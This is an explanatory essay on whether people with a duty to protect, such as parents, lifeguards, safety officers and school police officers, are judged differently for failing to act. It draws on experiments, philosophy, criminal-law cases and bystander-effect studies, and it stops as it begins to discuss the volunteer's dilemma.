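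The source of a protector's duty affects how far a result about one protector applies to another. If a mother's duty comes from kinship, we can learn little from experiments on parents about lifeguards, and even less about an employee who was named safety officer without being asked.

### Relatives, friends and strangers

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, isolated the effect of kinship by making the relatives in their stories otherwise like strangers. In one story, John sees a woman moving into a flat down the hall. Depending on the version, she is a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. He stays in and plays video games instead of helping with her furniture. The cousin has done nothing for John lately and has little reason to rely on him, so any difference in how people judge him should come from the kinship.

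In three of McManus and colleagues' five experiments, American participants judged people who failed to help. They judged those who neglected a relative more harshly, but the differences were small (*d* = 0.16 with 304 participants, 0.34 with 305, and 0.39 for the everyday stories in the last experiment). When asked about obligation, participants also rated neglecting a relative as the greater breach. These ratings helped explain the moral judgments even after the researchers controlled for how unusual the behaviour seemed.

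The last experiment added stories about jobs that require impartiality. In one, a student emails Debbie, a professor, asking to meet about graduate school. The student is either a stranger or her cousin's daughter, and Debbie replies that she can't meet. Of the 388 participants, 192 read everyday stories and 196 read stories about jobs. The table shows how good they thought the unhelpful person was, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neither good nor bad.

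| Setting | Failed to help a stranger | Failed to help a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 3.81 | 3.34 |
| Job requiring impartiality | 3.32 | 3.33 |

In the job stories, it made no difference whether the neglected person was a relative, and neglecting a stranger looked about as bad as neglecting a relative did in the stories about everyday life. This suggests that a job can create a duty as strong as a family tie. But the comparison is between different stories, and a tie to a forgotten cousin is among the weakest family ties. The results therefore don't show that a professor owes her students as much as a mother owes her baby.

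Earp and colleagues suggest that relationships matter because of what people expect them to provide. They asked 423 Americans to rate how far each of 20 relationships should involve care, from −100 to 100. The average was 92 for romantic partners, 25 for housemates and 8 for a boss and an employee. Another 1,320 people each rated how wrong 12 everyday actions, such as walking away from someone who is crying, would be in one of ten relationships. The more two relationships differed in expected care, the more they tended to differ in how wrong a lack of care seemed. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) put this correlation at 0.50 in *Author Correction*, slightly higher than they had first reported.

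Genetic relatedness did not predict the ratings, but only two of the ten relationships (parent-child and sibling) were between relatives, so an effect would have been easy to miss. The experiments with the cousin suggest a small effect. Both results make sense if kinship matters mostly because people expect relatives to look after each other. In *Young children's moral judgments depend on the social relationship between agents*, even six-year-olds expected a parent to make a sacrifice for a child more than they expected a child to make one for a peer, and they more often explained this by saying that the parent "has to help". But a parent also has authority and more means to help, so this comparison does not isolate kinship.

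A relationship may also make harmful acts seem worse, so none of this shows that it narrows the act-omission gap. McManus and colleagues cite research in which people condemned those who abused family members more harshly than those who abused friends or coworkers. Some relationships instead make harmful acts more acceptable. According to *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, people accept cruel remarks about their weight from their parents that would be taboo from a colleague.

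Studying friendship lets researchers compare relationships without involving kinship. Marshall, Wynn and Bloom (2020), in *Do Children and Adults Take Social Relationship Into Account*, told 214 children and 72 adults about a person in need, and about a friend and a stranger who either helped that person or did not. Showing participants both characters may make the friendship seem more important. In *Children Can Consider Social Relationships When Evaluating Liars*, children and adults who judged a single hurtful lie were equally negative whether the liar was a friend, a classmate or an enemy. When they compared two people who had told the same lie, they judged the friend more negatively than the classmate.

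The relationship affected judgments of these lies about as much as judgments of failures to help, which suggests that it didn't change the gap between the two. But Haidt and Baron found that friendship made people judge a car seller's silence more harshly and hardly affected how they judged his lie. Perhaps cheating a stranger over a car already seems so bad that friendship can't make it seem much worse, whereas hurting a stranger's feelings seems less bad to begin with.

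### Authority, pay and being the only one there

People in authority can usually stop wrongdoing more easily than a peer can, which is a good reason to give them a duty to do so. Marshall, Mermin-Bunnell and Bloom (2020), in *Developing judgments about peers' obligation to intervene*, asked 232 children aged four to seven and 76 adults about someone who witnesses bad behaviour. Participants of all ages thought an authority figure had to intervene, but only the younger children thought an ordinary person did too.

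People do not necessarily expect those in charge to fulfil their duty to protect. In *Young children and adults associate social power with indifference to others' needs* (2020), older children and adults thought a subordinate would be more likely than an authority to help a third party.

Authority is also different from a duty to protect. Earp and colleagues' participants strongly expected hierarchy between a boss and an employee (85 out of 100) but expected very little care. The superiors in Haidt and Baron's stories may therefore have been weaker examples of protectors than the friends.

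Pay and training are hard to isolate because they usually come with an assigned job, as they do for Debbie, but imagined cases help a little. A volunteer lifeguard seems to have the same duty to rescue as a paid one, so pay can't be necessary. A trained lifeguard on holiday at someone else's beach should go in if nobody else will, like any strong swimmer. But she is free to read a book instead of watching the water, so her training affects her abilities more than her duties.

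Accepting a dangerous job may, however, affect how much risk a protector must take. Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, argues that an ordinary rescuer need not accept death or a permanent loss such as paralysis, but a lifeguard or bodyguard may have to risk her life. Bauhn thinks this extra duty must rest on a voluntary commitment.

Being the only person who can help creates a duty even for someone with no special role. In Bauhn's example, a child is drowning in a pond in front of the child's parents, a lifeguard employed there, the person who pushed the child in, and an unrelated passer-by. The parents, the lifeguard and the pusher have what Bauhn calls *relational duties*, and the passer-by may leave the rescue to them. If they all refuse, the passer-by has a *duty of necessity*, because the child will otherwise die. The others are then responsible both for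 not helping the child and for leaving the passer-by to make up for their failure.

Putting one person in charge can also create a duty to protect, because that person can't say the task belonged to everyone. Pomona College's *Shared Responsibility* (2019), a set of course notes, describes the philosopher Cohen's argument that someone can fail to prevent a death without letting anyone die. Cohen is discussing people who could give more to famine relief, a task they share with many others. A lifeguard alone on duty can't make that argument about a swimmer in front of her.

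### Roles that nobody agreed to

Philosophers disagree about whether a role can bind someone who never accepted it. A paid lifeguard agreed to the job, whereas a father may not have planned to have a child, and Priya, an engineer, learns from a notice that her employer has made her safety officer.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), used the term *role-responsibility* for the duties that come with a position. He included any task a person is given, by agreement or otherwise, so all three people have role-responsibility. But the term only describes what a position involves, not why anyone morally ought to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* points out that the commandant of a Nazi concentration camp also had duties that came with his position, and they gave him no moral reason to kill anyone.

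*Voluntarists* hold that people acquire special duties only through voluntary actions, such as promises and contracts. General duties, such as the duty not to kill, apply to everyone without agreement. The voluntarist view easily explains the lifeguard's duty, and it fits Tomasello's (2019) observation that obligations are typically connected to agreements or promises.

Voluntarists have more trouble explaining the father's duty, since his baby needs food whether or not he agreed to provide it. They could say that he accepted the duty by having sex, but then his duty seems to come from having caused the child to exist. The philosopher David Archard defends that causal view, although he thinks a parent can meet the obligation by finding someone else to raise the child. But the causal view makes it hard to explain why the landlord who rented the couple a private flat has no obligation to the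 child. Voluntarists would say that Priya has no duty unless her contract allows her employer to assign such tasks or she starts doing the job.

In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon rejected voluntarism, arguing that political, family and occupational roles can bind people who did not choose them if the roles are *reflectively acceptable*. This means that people who stepped back and thought about the roles would judge that someone ought to fill them. The father's role meets this test and Priya's presumably does too, but the commandant's does not.

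An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a role can be good and still not bind someone. If neighbours start a worthwhile reading group and declare that everyone in the area is a member who must attend meetings, a resident who never joined does nothing wrong by staying at home. Simmons's *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) also defends a version of the voluntarist view against Hardimon.

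Goodin (1985) argues in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* that special responsibilities arise because someone is vulnerable, whether or not anyone else has made a commitment. This explains why the father must feed his baby and why nobody has to attend the reading group, since missing a meeting puts no one in danger. But a drowning swimmer is vulnerable to the choices of everyone on the beach who can swim, so vulnerability alone does not determine whose job the rescue is.

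In *Fellow Countrymen* (1988), Goodin describes special duties as general duties that a community has divided among particular people. Everyone has a reason to prevent drownings, but 200 rescuers would get in each other's way, so it makes sense to give the job to one good swimmer. Goodin accepts that the choice of person is often largely arbitrary, but he holds that the special duty gets its moral force from the general duty behind it.

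On this view, Priya may have a duty even though nobody asked her. Before the notice went up, several colleagues might have checked the safety guard on a cutting machine, but now they see her name and stop checking. If she ignores the notice and tells nobody, they are in more danger than if her employer had named no one. She may be entitled to refuse the job, but she should then tell them she isn't doing it. If nobody has read the notice, nobody relies on her, and it is much less clear that she owes them more than any other colleague does.

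The table shows whether each person has a duty to protect on these views.

| View | Father of an unplanned child | Paid lifeguard | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntarist | Only if he did something that counts as accepting it | Yes, she took the job | Only if her contract covers it or she accepts |
| Hardimon | Yes, if fatherhood is a role someone ought to fill | Yes | Probably, if the workplace needs a safety officer |
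| Goodin | Yes, the baby depends on him | Yes, swimmers depend on her | As far as her colleagues depend on her |

Onlookers might blame Priya even if the voluntarists are right. Tomasello notes that outsiders sometimes think a person has an obligation that the person does not recognise. In the earlier story about Kate and the machine, making Kate the backup was enough for most participants to call her omission a cause of the breakdown, but a backup has usually agreed to be one. Researchers could separately vary whether the employer names Priya, whether she agrees, and whether her colleagues know. If blame depends mainly on agreement, she should get little when she never accepted the job, whereas her colleagues' beliefs should matter more if blame depends on reliance.

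### Whether letting someone die can be as bad as killing

How people judge a protector's conduct does not settle how bad it is. Suppose two fathers want to be rid of their babies. One smothers his, and the other stops feeding his until it dies. Their motive and the outcome are the same, and either could easily have kept his child alive.

The usual reasons for thinking that letting someone die is less bad than killing hardly apply to the father who let his baby starve. A stranger who walks past a drowning child leaves the child no worse off than if he had been somewhere else. But other people assumed the father would feed his baby, so they didn't, and the baby is worse off for having been in his care. The stranger can also object that a duty to save everyone would take over his life, whereas feeding one baby is a limited task that the father could have handed to someone else. These are good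 reasons to think he is as bad as the father who smothered his child.

A lifeguard who freezes while a swimmer drowns breaches her duty without malice, so her case doesn't settle whether a malicious omission is less bad than a malicious act. Someone might object that she isn't a murderer, but neither is a lifeguard who panics and throws a heavy float that knocks the swimmer unconscious. Both lack a murderer's motive, even though the second lifeguard causes the death by acting.

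Some breaches of duty may deserve no blame. *Responsibility without Consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) quotes Hart as saying that people can be responsible for failing to pay attention, but not if an examination shows that they could not have done what they failed to do. This might excuse a lifeguard who was so terrified that she could not move.

The experiments with John's cousin also show that a person's reasons can matter even when the breach stays the same. In one version, John plays video games instead of helping his cousin, and in another he helps another new neighbour instead. Across such stories, participants rated people who helped the stranger 5.80 out of 9 for moral goodness on average, compared with 4.28 for those who helped nobody. They also thought that helping the stranger violated the obligation less than helping nobody did. Part of the difference must be credit for the good deed.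 Kupfer and colleagues add that the weight people give to mental states varies with the relationship, so the same panic might not excuse a lifeguard and a stranger equally.

A better argument against equal blame is that a duty to rescue is easier to override than the ban on killing. A lifeguard may let one swimmer drown if she can reach only one of two, and she may stay out of the water if the sea would almost certainly kill her. But she may not drown a swimmer to save another or to save herself. Even on Bauhn's demanding view, she has to risk her life but not give it up.

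But this shows only that the duty to rescue has more exceptions, not that breaking it is less bad when no exception applies. If a lifeguard spitefully lets a swimmer drown in a calm sea with nobody else to save, the fact that a storm would have excused her does not make her failure less bad.

Protectors can also resign, but nobody can resign from the duty not to kill. This might suggest that letting someone die only breaks an arrangement, while killing wrongs the victim regardless of any arrangement. Some philosophers think instead that everyone already has a reason to help and that a relationship strengthens it. If so, the spiteful lifeguard wrongs the swimmer as a person, as a spiteful stranger would, and her job makes the wrong worse. How close that wrong comes to killing then depends on how much her job adds.

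Having the role of protector makes a failure to act much worse when the victim depends entirely on the protector and others have stayed away because of her. The role matters much less in Priya's case if her colleagues have never seen the notice with her name on it. Suppose she sees a loose guard on the machine, dislikes the man who uses it and says nothing. Her silence is terrible, but it would be nearly as bad if the notice had never named her, and it still seems less bad than loosening the guard herself.

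## How criminal law and juries treat protectors who do nothing

Suppose Priya says nothing about the loose guard, and the machine kills the man she dislikes. If she had a legal duty to deal with the guard, prosecutors in many countries could charge her with the same crime as someone who had loosened it to kill him. Without that duty, she would have committed no crime in England or most of the United States, even if she wanted him dead.

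The law as written, then, treats harmful acts and omissions alike when a person has a duty to act, but extremely differently when they have none. A duty made much less difference to the sentences that lay people set in a study. Juries have also acquitted two school police officers whom prosecutors accused of failing to act during shootings.

### The legal test

Before convicting someone of causing harm by omission, a court usually has to settle five questions:

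1. *Duty*: did the law require the defendant to act?
2. *Breach*: did the defendant fail to do what the law required?
3. *Ability*: could the defendant have done it?
4. *Causation*: would doing it have prevented the harm?
5. *State of mind*: did the defendant intend the harm, knowingly risk it, or show whatever degree of carelessness the offence requires?

Under the Model Penal Code, a template that American lawyers drew up for state legislatures, a defendant who was physically capable of acting can be liable for a pure omission on either of two grounds in section 2.01(3). The definition of the offence may state that an omission is enough, as with failing to file a tax return, or some other law may impose a duty to act. The second ground matters most for protectors because it lets prosecutors charge someone who did nothing with a crime that the law defines as an act, such as killing.

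That other law can be civil law. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §702-203* gives the example of a parent who is required by civil law to feed an infant. If the parent fails to do so and the infant dies, the crime can be murder for an intentional omission or manslaughter for a reckless one. The law therefore compares acts and omissions with the same state of mind, as the strict definition of omission bias requires.

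A much-cited American list of duties comes from *Jones v. United States* (1962), a D.C. Circuit case about a starved baby. Mary Jones was looking after Anthony Lee Green, the son of a family friend, when he died of malnutrition at ten months. He weighed 7 pounds 13 ounces, when about 14 pounds would have been normal. His mother had agreed to pay Jones for looking after his older brother, but the two women seem to have made no specific agreement about paying for Anthony. A jury convicted Jones of involuntary manslaughter and acquitted the mother. The appeals court thought there was enough evidence of neglect to put to a jury, but it overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not told jurors that they had to find that Jones had a legal duty to feed the baby in order to convict her.

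The court listed at least four situations in which someone has such a duty:

- A statute requires them to care for the other person.
- They have a certain status relationship to that person, such as parent to child.
- They have taken on a contractual duty of care.
- They have voluntarily taken over the care of a helpless person and secluded that person so that others cannot help.

A lifeguard's duty usually comes from a contract. Priya's might too, if her contract covers safety work.

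Under Section 13 of the German Criminal Code (1998), someone who fails to prevent a result is liable only if they were legally responsible for ensuring that it did not occur, and only if the omission is equivalent to committing the offence by a positive act. A second subsection allows but does not require a lower sentence, whereas the code requires one for someone who merely assists another person's crime. A father who starves his baby therefore commits the same offence as one who smothers his, and a German judge can sentence him as severely or somewhat less severely.

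The Swiss Criminal Code (1937) also bases duties to act on law and contract. It adds duties for people who created the danger and for people who voluntarily joined a group whose members share a risk, as climbers on one rope presumably do.

Some scholars object that this stretches the meaning of words. According to *Omissions*, a section of a criminal law textbook, it is questionable whether someone who stands by while another person dies has "killed" that person, even if she had a duty to step in; she may only have permitted the death. American courts almost never refuse to convict on this ground, but many participants gave a similar reason for judging the tennis player's silence less harshly.

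### The gatekeeper's lunch

The English case *Rex v Pittwood* (1902) shows how the test works. Pittwood was a railway gatekeeper near Glastonbury whose job was to keep the gate at a crossing shut whenever a train was passing. One July afternoon he propped it open for a cart, forgot about it and went to lunch. About ten minutes later, a train hit a hay cart on the line and killed a man named White.

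Pittwood's duty came from his job, and the court held that it existed to protect the public. He breached it by leaving the gate open with a train on the way. He could have shut the gate but forgot. A shut gate would have kept the hay cart off the line, and the train driver saw the cart only from a few yards away, too late to stop. The defence suggested that Pittwood had merely been inattentive, which would not have been criminal, but the court found him grossly negligent and held him liable for manslaughter.

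The University of London's Undergraduate Laws Blog (2024) notes that England has no Good Samaritan law and no general liability for omissions. A passer-by who saw the open gate, heard the train and walked on, hoping to see a crash, would therefore be guilty of nothing, while the gatekeeper is guilty of manslaughter despite wishing nobody any harm. Most people would presumably think worse of the passer-by. A legal duty decides whether there is a case at all, but in ordinary blame it is only one consideration, and malice can easily outweigh it.

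Pittwood's case is also less purely a case of omission than textbook summaries suggest. He had propped the gate open himself, and the court called his conduct *misfeasance*, which means doing something badly rather than not doing it. A gatekeeper who arrived for work, found the gate already open and left it that way would be a better example of a protector who does nothing, because he would have the same duty but would not have created the danger.

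### A guard, a father and a float

Robinson and Darley (1995), in *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, tested whether lay people agree with these rules. Participants read about Walt, who is on a pier when a stranger named Pete pushes 16-year-old Vic into deep water and runs away. Walt can't swim, but he could save Vic by throwing him a float. He is practically certain that Vic will drown otherwise, and he doesn't want that to happen. He doesn't throw the float, and Vic drowns. Walt explains that he "just didn't want to get too involved".

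Depending on the version, Walt is Vic's father, a stranger to Vic, or a security guard whose job is to protect people on the pier. In another version, he is a stranger who has sent a second bystander for help, saying he will see what he can do. Participants assigned Pete and Walt penalties on a scale from no liability to death, with liability without punishment and increasingly long prison terms in between. The published percentages fit a sample of 28 or 29 people, so they are rough.

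The sentences in the table are those that correspond to Walt's average score on this scale.

| Walt's role | Sentence for Walt | Participants who would punish him | Typical legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 7 weeks | 48% | No liability |
| Father | 1.2 years | 69% | Same liability as Pete |
| Stranger who took on the rescue | About 2 years | 76% | Same liability as Pete |
| Security guard | 3.8 years | 90% | Same liability as Pete |

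Participants gave Pete about 24 years in every version, and all of them would have punished him. They gave each of the three protectors a much longer sentence than the stranger, so they recognised the same duties as the law does. But the guard's sentence was less than a sixth of Pete's. Robinson and Darley concluded that legislators should treat deaths by omission as a less serious grade of offence, even when the person had a duty to act.

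Pete and Walt differ in more than whether they acted, so this result is weaker support than it looks for the view that harmful acts stay worse. Pete attacked a boy, while in the story Walt did not want him to drown. When asked on a scale from 1 to 9 whether each man wanted Vic to die, participants gave Pete an average of about 6 and Walt between 3.4 and 4.8, depending on the version. Both men were practically certain that Vic would die, which is enough for many homicide laws to treat them alike, but lay people may care a good deal about whether someone wanted a death or only expected it. Robinson and Darley accept that this difference could explain part of the result.

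The study also doesn't show how a duty affects the gap, because Pete is always a stranger to Vic. Participants never judged a guard who pushes a boy off the pier he is paid to protect, and they might have given that guard more than 24 years.

Even if Pete's sentence is a fair benchmark, how much the gap narrows depends on the units. On Robinson and Darley's scale, the difference between Pete and Walt falls from 5.6 points when Walt is a stranger to 2.4 when he is the guard. In years, it falls only from about 24 to about 21. The ratio of Pete's sentence to Walt's falls from about 170 to about six.

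The father received the shortest sentence of the three protectors, even though a parent's duty is strong. The differences among the three were not statistically reliable, so this may be chance. If it isn't, participants may have felt that losing his son had already punished him. They could then blame him more than the guard and still send him to prison for less time, so sentences are not a reliable measure of blame.

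Participants were also stricter than the law about strangers. Although fewer than half would have punished the stranger for not throwing the float, 79% would have held him criminally liable. In another version, there is no float and Walt would have to dive into water with man-eating sharks. Even then, 45% would have held him liable, though only 14% would have punished him. Some participants apparently wanted a conviction without a sentence, to express disapproval. Robinson and Darley take the results as support for laws like those in Rhode Island and Wisconsin, which require people to help strangers in serious danger and impose only minor penalties on those who don't. The law treats a duty as either present or absent, while participants adjusted the penalty to how close Walt was to Vic, what he had taken on and how much risk or effort a rescue would have involved.

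### Officers accused of not going in

Real prosecutions of protectors are harder to interpret than stories about Walt. Scot Peterson was the armed sheriff's deputy assigned to Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, where a former student killed 17 people in February 2018. Peterson took cover outside the building and did not go in during the shooting. Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of felony child neglect, three counts of culpable negligence, and perjury over his account of what he had heard. The neglect and negligence charges covered only people shot after he reached the building, since he could hardly have saved those shot earlier.

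Florida's neglect law applied to caregivers, so prosecutors had to argue that a school deputy was one. His lawyers denied this. They also said that echoes had kept him from telling where the shots came from. If that was true, he had not knowingly left the children to the gunman. In June 2023, the jury acquitted him on all counts.

Adrian Gonzales was a school district police officer in Uvalde, Texas, and one of the first to reach Robb Elementary School in May 2022, when a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers. JURIST's *Texas court acquits Uvalde police officer on charges* (2026) reports that he was charged with 29 counts of abandoning or endangering a child, one for each child who died and one for each of ten who survived. Prosecutors argued that he had a mandated duty to "go to the shots", according to the Washington Examiner's *Former Uvalde school police officer acquitted on child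 endangerment charges* (2026), and he faced up to two years in prison.

His lawyers said that he had acted bravely by entering early, according to American School & University's *Jury acquits former Uvalde (Texas) school police officer*. They also said that he had been unfairly singled out from the hundreds of officers who came to the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In January 2026, after a trial of nearly three weeks, jurors deliberated for more than seven hours and acquitted him on every count.

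Ten of the counts concerned children who lived, so prosecutors were accusing Gonzales of leaving children in danger rather than causing their deaths. They therefore did not have to prove that a particular child would have survived if he had moved faster. The maximum sentence was also far below the penalty for murder. Nobody suggested that he shared the gunman's intention, so his case provides little evidence of how jurors would treat an officer who stood by because he wanted the children dead.

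The complaint about being singled out is not part of the five-part test. If Gonzales had a duty and broke it, he would not be excused because hundreds of other officers broke theirs. But jurors may have found it hard to punish one officer for what looked like a failure by all of them. Education Week's *Officer's Acquittal Brings Uvalde Attack's Other Criminal Case to the Forefront* (2026) describes the trial as a rare prosecution and notes that prosecutors charged only one other officer, Pete Arredondo, then the school district's police chief. He faces ten counts of endangering students by responding too slowly. ABC13 Houston's *Former Uvalde school police chief set to appear in court* (2026) explains that his case stalled over lawsuits seeking to make federal border agents testify. In June 2026, he received a court date in 2027 (Evans, *Uvalde school shooting*, 2026). As chief, Arredondo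 may find it harder to argue that he was one officer among hundreds.

### Parents who supplied a gun

Juries reached the opposite result with James and Jennifer Crumbley, whose 15-year-old son killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan in November 2021. The son used a pistol James had bought four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, school staff showed both parents a violent drawing by their son that included a gun. The parents did not take him home or mention the pistol.

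Prosecutors charged each parent with four counts of involuntary manslaughter and offered jurors two theories. Either the parents had been grossly negligent in leaving the gun and ammunition where their son could get them, or they had failed in a parent's legal duty to take reasonable care to stop a child from harming others. Both parents said they could not have foreseen the shooting. Jennifer's defence added that James was responsible for storing the gun, and James's lawyer argued that James had not known his son could get it. Separate juries convicted Jennifer in February 2024 and James in March, and each received a sentence of 10 to 15 years.

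The parents' failure to take their son home was an omission, but buying the pistol was an act. Leaving it unsecured falls somewhere between the two, like the gatekeeper's leaving the gate open, because the parents had brought the danger into the house. The verdicts therefore do not show that a jury would convict parents who had only ignored their son's drawing, if he had found a stranger's gun.

The Crumbleys' act may help explain why they went to prison and the officers did not, but the cases differ in too many other ways to conclude that it was the reason. Parents clearly have a legal duty towards their children, while Peterson's lawyers could dispute whether he was a caregiver at all. The Crumbleys also had time to think and could have asked their son about the gun at no risk to themselves, whereas the officers had only minutes, incomplete information and good reason to fear for their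 lives.

### What a verdict measures

A juror can blame a defendant severely and still have to acquit. American criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* quotes the principle that nobody should be found guilty without "utmost certainty". Jurors have a lot to be uncertain about in omission cases. If a juror were 90% sure of each of the five points in the test, and the points were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. Jurors don't calculate like this, but a juror could still think each accusation probably true and the case as a whole unproven.

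Relatives of the victims may draw the same distinction. Jesse Rizo, whose nine-year-old niece died in Uvalde, told reporters after the acquittal that he respected the jury's decision. He also said that people entrust a school police officer "to do what is right" and asked what message the verdict sent. The acquittal does not show which of the five points the jurors doubted, or whether they thought Gonzales had behaved well.

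Convictions are not much easier to interpret. A jury chooses between guilty and not guilty, so its verdict does not measure how much worse one defendant is than another. Legislators set the range of sentences. Prosecutors decide whom to charge, so the few protectors who are tried are not typical. Juries also don't judge an equivalent harmful act for comparison, so the Gonzales verdict cannot show whether his duty narrowed the gap in blame between acts and omissions.

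The Crumbley verdicts show that another person's deliberate crime doesn't always excuse a protector, though it is about as strong a rival cause as a defendant could point to. Two juries held the parents criminally responsible for the deaths even though their son chose to shoot. Participants in Robinson and Darley's study similarly gave a prison sentence to a security guard for a drowning that Pete had started.

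## Whether naming one responder makes help more likely

Adrian Gonzales's lawyers complained that prosecutors had singled him out from the hundreds of officers who came to the school. Singling out one person after a disaster may be unfair, but doing so beforehand may get someone to act. *Designation* means naming the person or system that must respond. It is meant to prevent *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. However, everyone else may stop watching once one person has the job.

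### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave the classic demonstration of diffusion of responsibility. They put each of 72 students at New York University alone in a small room to discuss college life over an intercom with one, two or five other students. The other voices were recordings. One recorded student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out whether anyone else was doing anything. The researchers timed how long each participant took to leave the room and report the seizure to an assistant down the hall. These were the results for the main groups:

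| Other people who could hear the victim | Participants | Reported the seizure before his voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought that nobody else could hear the victim eventually reported the seizure, compared with only 62% of those who believed that four others were listening. The participants who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent, as many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these participants were still deciding whether to help when the experiment ended after six minutes.

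People may be less likely to help when others are present for several reasons. Everyone present may share the duty to help and any blame for doing nothing, so each person feels less of both. Someone else may also be helping already, and a second helper could get in the way. Naming one person puts the duty and the blame back on that person, but it gives everyone else a better reason to assume that help is on its way.

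The victim needs only one person to help. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. With the rates in the table, that gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. Extra listeners would have made almost no difference to whether the victim got help by the time his voice cut out, but they would have delayed it enough that a drowning swimmer could easily die. Darley and Latané calculate that after 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five listeners had no chance.

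Darley and Latané began from newspaper reports that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping. That story is doubtful, but as *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (2007) points out, their experimental finding does not depend on it. Outside the laboratory, though, crowds often help. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in over 90%, and help was more likely when more people were there. A victim can be more likely to get help from a crowd than from a lone bystander, even if each person in the crowd is less likely to help. Designating one person and sending everyone else away would therefore make some victims less safe.

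Bystanders also take their cue from other people's calm and worry about how they will look to others. Schwartz and Gottlieb, in *Bystander reactions to a violent theft*, separated these influences from diffusion of responsibility. They exposed 72 male Israeli students to a violent crime during a staged discussion, and varied whether participants knew that other bystanders were not reacting and whether those bystanders knew what the participants did. Comparisons with students who were alone showed that diffusion of responsibility also reduced helping.

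An expert can be present without anyone having designated them to help. Five of Darley and Latané's participants believed that the only other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five reported the seizure themselves rather than leaving it to the student, though five people are too few to show much.

### Being asked, agreeing and being in charge

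A lifeguard's employer asked her to do the job, she agreed, and she now holds the post. Experiments on naming one responder usually involve only one or two of these three elements, which helps show how much each matters.

Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, staged thefts at Jones Beach, New York, in the summer of 1972. One researcher left a radio on a beach blanket and walked away, and another came and took it. According to Posner (2020), 19 of 20 onlookers intervened when the owner had asked them to watch the radio, compared with four of 20 when the owner had not. People who had agreed to keep watch were also more likely to notice the theft, which matters for lifeguards because they cannot rescue a swimmer they have not seen. Moriarty found that commitment also made people more likely to stop the theft of a suitcase in New York cafeterias.

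A request may also help people understand what they are seeing. ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009) restaged the beach thefts and included a man nobody had asked to keep watch. He said he was going to call the lifeguard but then thought, "Maybe it's nothing." If the owner had asked him to watch her things, he would have had less reason to think the thief was a friend of hers.

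Moriarty's participants both heard a request and agreed to it, so his results cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of agreeing. Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, reports that a verbal commitment was "absolutely necessary" for bystanders to intervene in a pretest. In the main experiments, where bystanders promised to watch someone's belongings, the promise was not always enough. Women often stopped the thief whatever the size of the loss, but men did so less often when the loss was small.

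Markey (2000) came closer to testing a request on its own. In 400 online chat groups, someone asked for help, either from the whole group or from one person by screen name. Nobody had promised anything beforehand. Help took an average of about 36 seconds when the request named a person and 52 seconds when it did not. Larger groups took longer to respond to a general request, but not to a request that named someone. Naming a person made help faster, but these averages don't measure whether it made help more likely.

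In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) made some participants leaders and others subordinates for a group task, then interrupted the task with a simulated choking fit. The subordinates generally did not help, but the leaders were quite likely to, even though their role concerned the task, not anyone's safety, and helping meant breaking the experiment's instructions and giving up the role. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that being a leader acts as a general cue that one is responsible. Leadership may also have given participants the confidence to break the rules. A safety officer without much authority might lack that confidence. Older children and adults in the research on social power expected the opposite result.

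| Study | Asked to help or keep watch? | Agreed beforehand? | Held a position? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey | Yes | No | No | Help came in 36 seconds instead of 52 |
| Moriarty, beach thefts | Yes | Yes | No | 19 of 20 intervened, compared with 4 of 20 |
| Baumeister and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Leaders were quite likely to help, and subordinates mostly did not |

The effects can't be compared fairly because the studies differ too much in what people had to do. Answering a question online takes almost no effort, while a thief might fight back. But each kind of designation seems to make help more likely by itself, so an employer's notice naming a safety officer may have some effect, provided the officer knows about it, as the leaders in Baumeister and colleagues' study knew about their role.

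Circumstances can single out one responder without anyone naming them. *Young children show the bystander effect in helping situations*, by Plötner and colleagues, tested whether five-year-olds would help an experimenter. According to Pacific Standard's *Bystander Effect Also Found Among Five-Year-Olds*, a third of the 60 children were alone with her, a third sat near two children who could have helped but had been told to stay passive, and a third were with two children who could not help because they were behind a barrier. Children helped at very high rates when alone and significantly less when the others were free to help. This difference disappeared when the others were behind the barrier, so the children held back because others could help, not because others were present.

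Plötner and colleagues also describe a 1970 experiment by Ervin Staub with a different result. Children heard another child fall from a chair in the next room. From the age of five, they helped more in pairs than alone, and a bystander effect appeared only at nine. Perhaps a companion made it less frightening to go and look. A lone designated responder has no such support, which might matter on a night shift.

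### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory can be used to estimate how reliable a designated person has to be. *Let George Do It* describes the *volunteer's dilemma*, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. Each of *N* people decides whether to help, without knowing what the others will do. Everyone gets a benefit *b* if at least one person helps, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who helps loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

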